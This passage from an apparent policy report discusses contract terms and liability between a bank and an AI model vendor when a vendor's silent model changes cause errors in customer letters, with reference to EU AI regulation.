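White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems. These include credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Fadilpašić's *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* (2026) points out that the delay does not cover the chatbot rules. If the bank let the combination chat directly with EU customers, it would already have to make clear that they were dealing with AI.

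### Contract terms that make accountability workable

A contract with the vendor can't remove the bank's duties to its customers, but it can give the bank the information it needs to meet them. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final guidance on third-party risk management* (2023) lists contract negotiation as a separate stage before ongoing monitoring. The bank has the most bargaining power then, because it hasn't yet built anything around the vendor's model.

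| Term | What the bank could ask for | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of change | 30 days' notice of planned changes behind a pinned version, including changes to routing and safety classifiers, and prompt notice of emergency fixes | The bank can test the pair before customers see the result |
| Version retention | Limited access to the old model for six months after retirement, for testing only | The bank can still run all four pairings |
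| Test access | Enough capacity for large tests, and permission to train the steering model on the base model's answers | Validation and retraining don't breach the vendor's terms |
| Incident information | Notice within 72 hours, with start and end times and a list of the bank's affected requests | The bank can find and correct the letters |
| Exit | Export of stored prompts and logs, deletion of customers' data, and a period of overlap with the next vendor | The bank can leave without losing its evidence |

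The periods in the table are suggestions. Emergency security fixes need an exception because 30 days' public notice of a weakness could help attackers. Keeping an old model available costs the vendor money, so the bank might have to pay extra for it.

Another clause could assign losses from the pairing effect to whichever side made the latest change without doing its part (giving notice for the vendor, testing for the bank). The bank would bear the loss if it released the pair untested after the vendor had announced its new model, and the vendor would bear it if it changed a model without notice after the bank had approved the pair.

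A large vendor may refuse most of these terms to one small customer. Several banks could negotiate together, or the bank could choose a smaller vendor or an open model that it runs itself. Liability caps are another obstacle. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees of $200,000, and a fault on the vendor's side leads to $1.5 million in redress, the bank would have to pay at least $1.3 million itself, even if replay clearly identified the cause.

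### Three positions on liability

Suppose the bank owes $100 for every wrong letter, and employees miss all the errors in the earlier example. The bank then owes $9,000 per 1,000 letters, including $7,000 from the rise in failures. There are three main views on who should ultimately bear such costs.

#### The deployer answers for everything

On this view, the bank pays the full $9,000. It chose to use the combination, it is the only company that can test the two models together, and it can switch them off. The customer borrowed from the bank and may never have heard of the vendor, so she shouldn't have to find out whose software misled her. Full liability also gives the bank a strong reason to test before it changes anything.

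The main difficulty is that the bank also pays for faults it could neither see nor prevent. If a vendor silently changes a model that 500 banks use, each bank must detect the change separately, although one notice from the vendor could warn them all. A vendor that bears none of the cost has less reason to send that notice.

#### The vendor shares liability for what only it can see

Here the customer could still claim the full amount from the bank, which could then recover part of it from the vendor. This puts some of the cost on the vendor, which can prevent certain faults most cheaply. Only the vendor knows when it changed its router or which requests a bug affected.

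Proof is the hard part because the vendor holds most of the evidence and may have retired the model the bank needs for replay. Even with complete evidence, the vendor's share of the $7,000 could be $3,000, $4,500 or $6,000, depending on how a court treats the pairing effect. Vendors can also reasonably object that they cannot test their models with thousands of private steering models they have never seen.

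Making the vendor liable only for unannounced changes and undisclosed incidents would avoid much of this dispute. A court could settle most such claims from the vendor's change log, and could assume that the base model was at fault if the vendor didn't produce it. The bank would remain liable for pairings it could have tested. This is the fairest division between the two companies, provided the customer doesn't have to wait for them to agree on it.

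#### Supervisors oversee large vendors directly

One faulty update could affect hundreds of banks on the same day. A supervisor with legal powers could examine the vendor's internal records, which no single customer can do, and require corrections before anyone had to prove a loss. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act and the UK's regime for critical third parties already apply this idea to some technology suppliers that financial firms depend on.

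The EU also supervises providers of general-purpose models directly. Under its code of practice, providers of the most capable models should assign four responsibilities for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists these as oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. If a vendor follows the code, a supervisor can find out who was responsible for a given risk. But these responsibilities concern large-scale harm, and a wrong sentence about interest in one bank's letters would rarely qualify.

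A vendor's supervisor doesn't see the combination either, which is the larger difficulty. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), the EU's AI Office generally supervises an AI system only if the same corporate group developed both the system and its underlying model. A bank that builds on another company's model remains under national supervision. If a pairing effect caused errors in the bank's letters, the national supervisor could examine the letters and the steering model, but the European Commission would have the power to investigate the base model.
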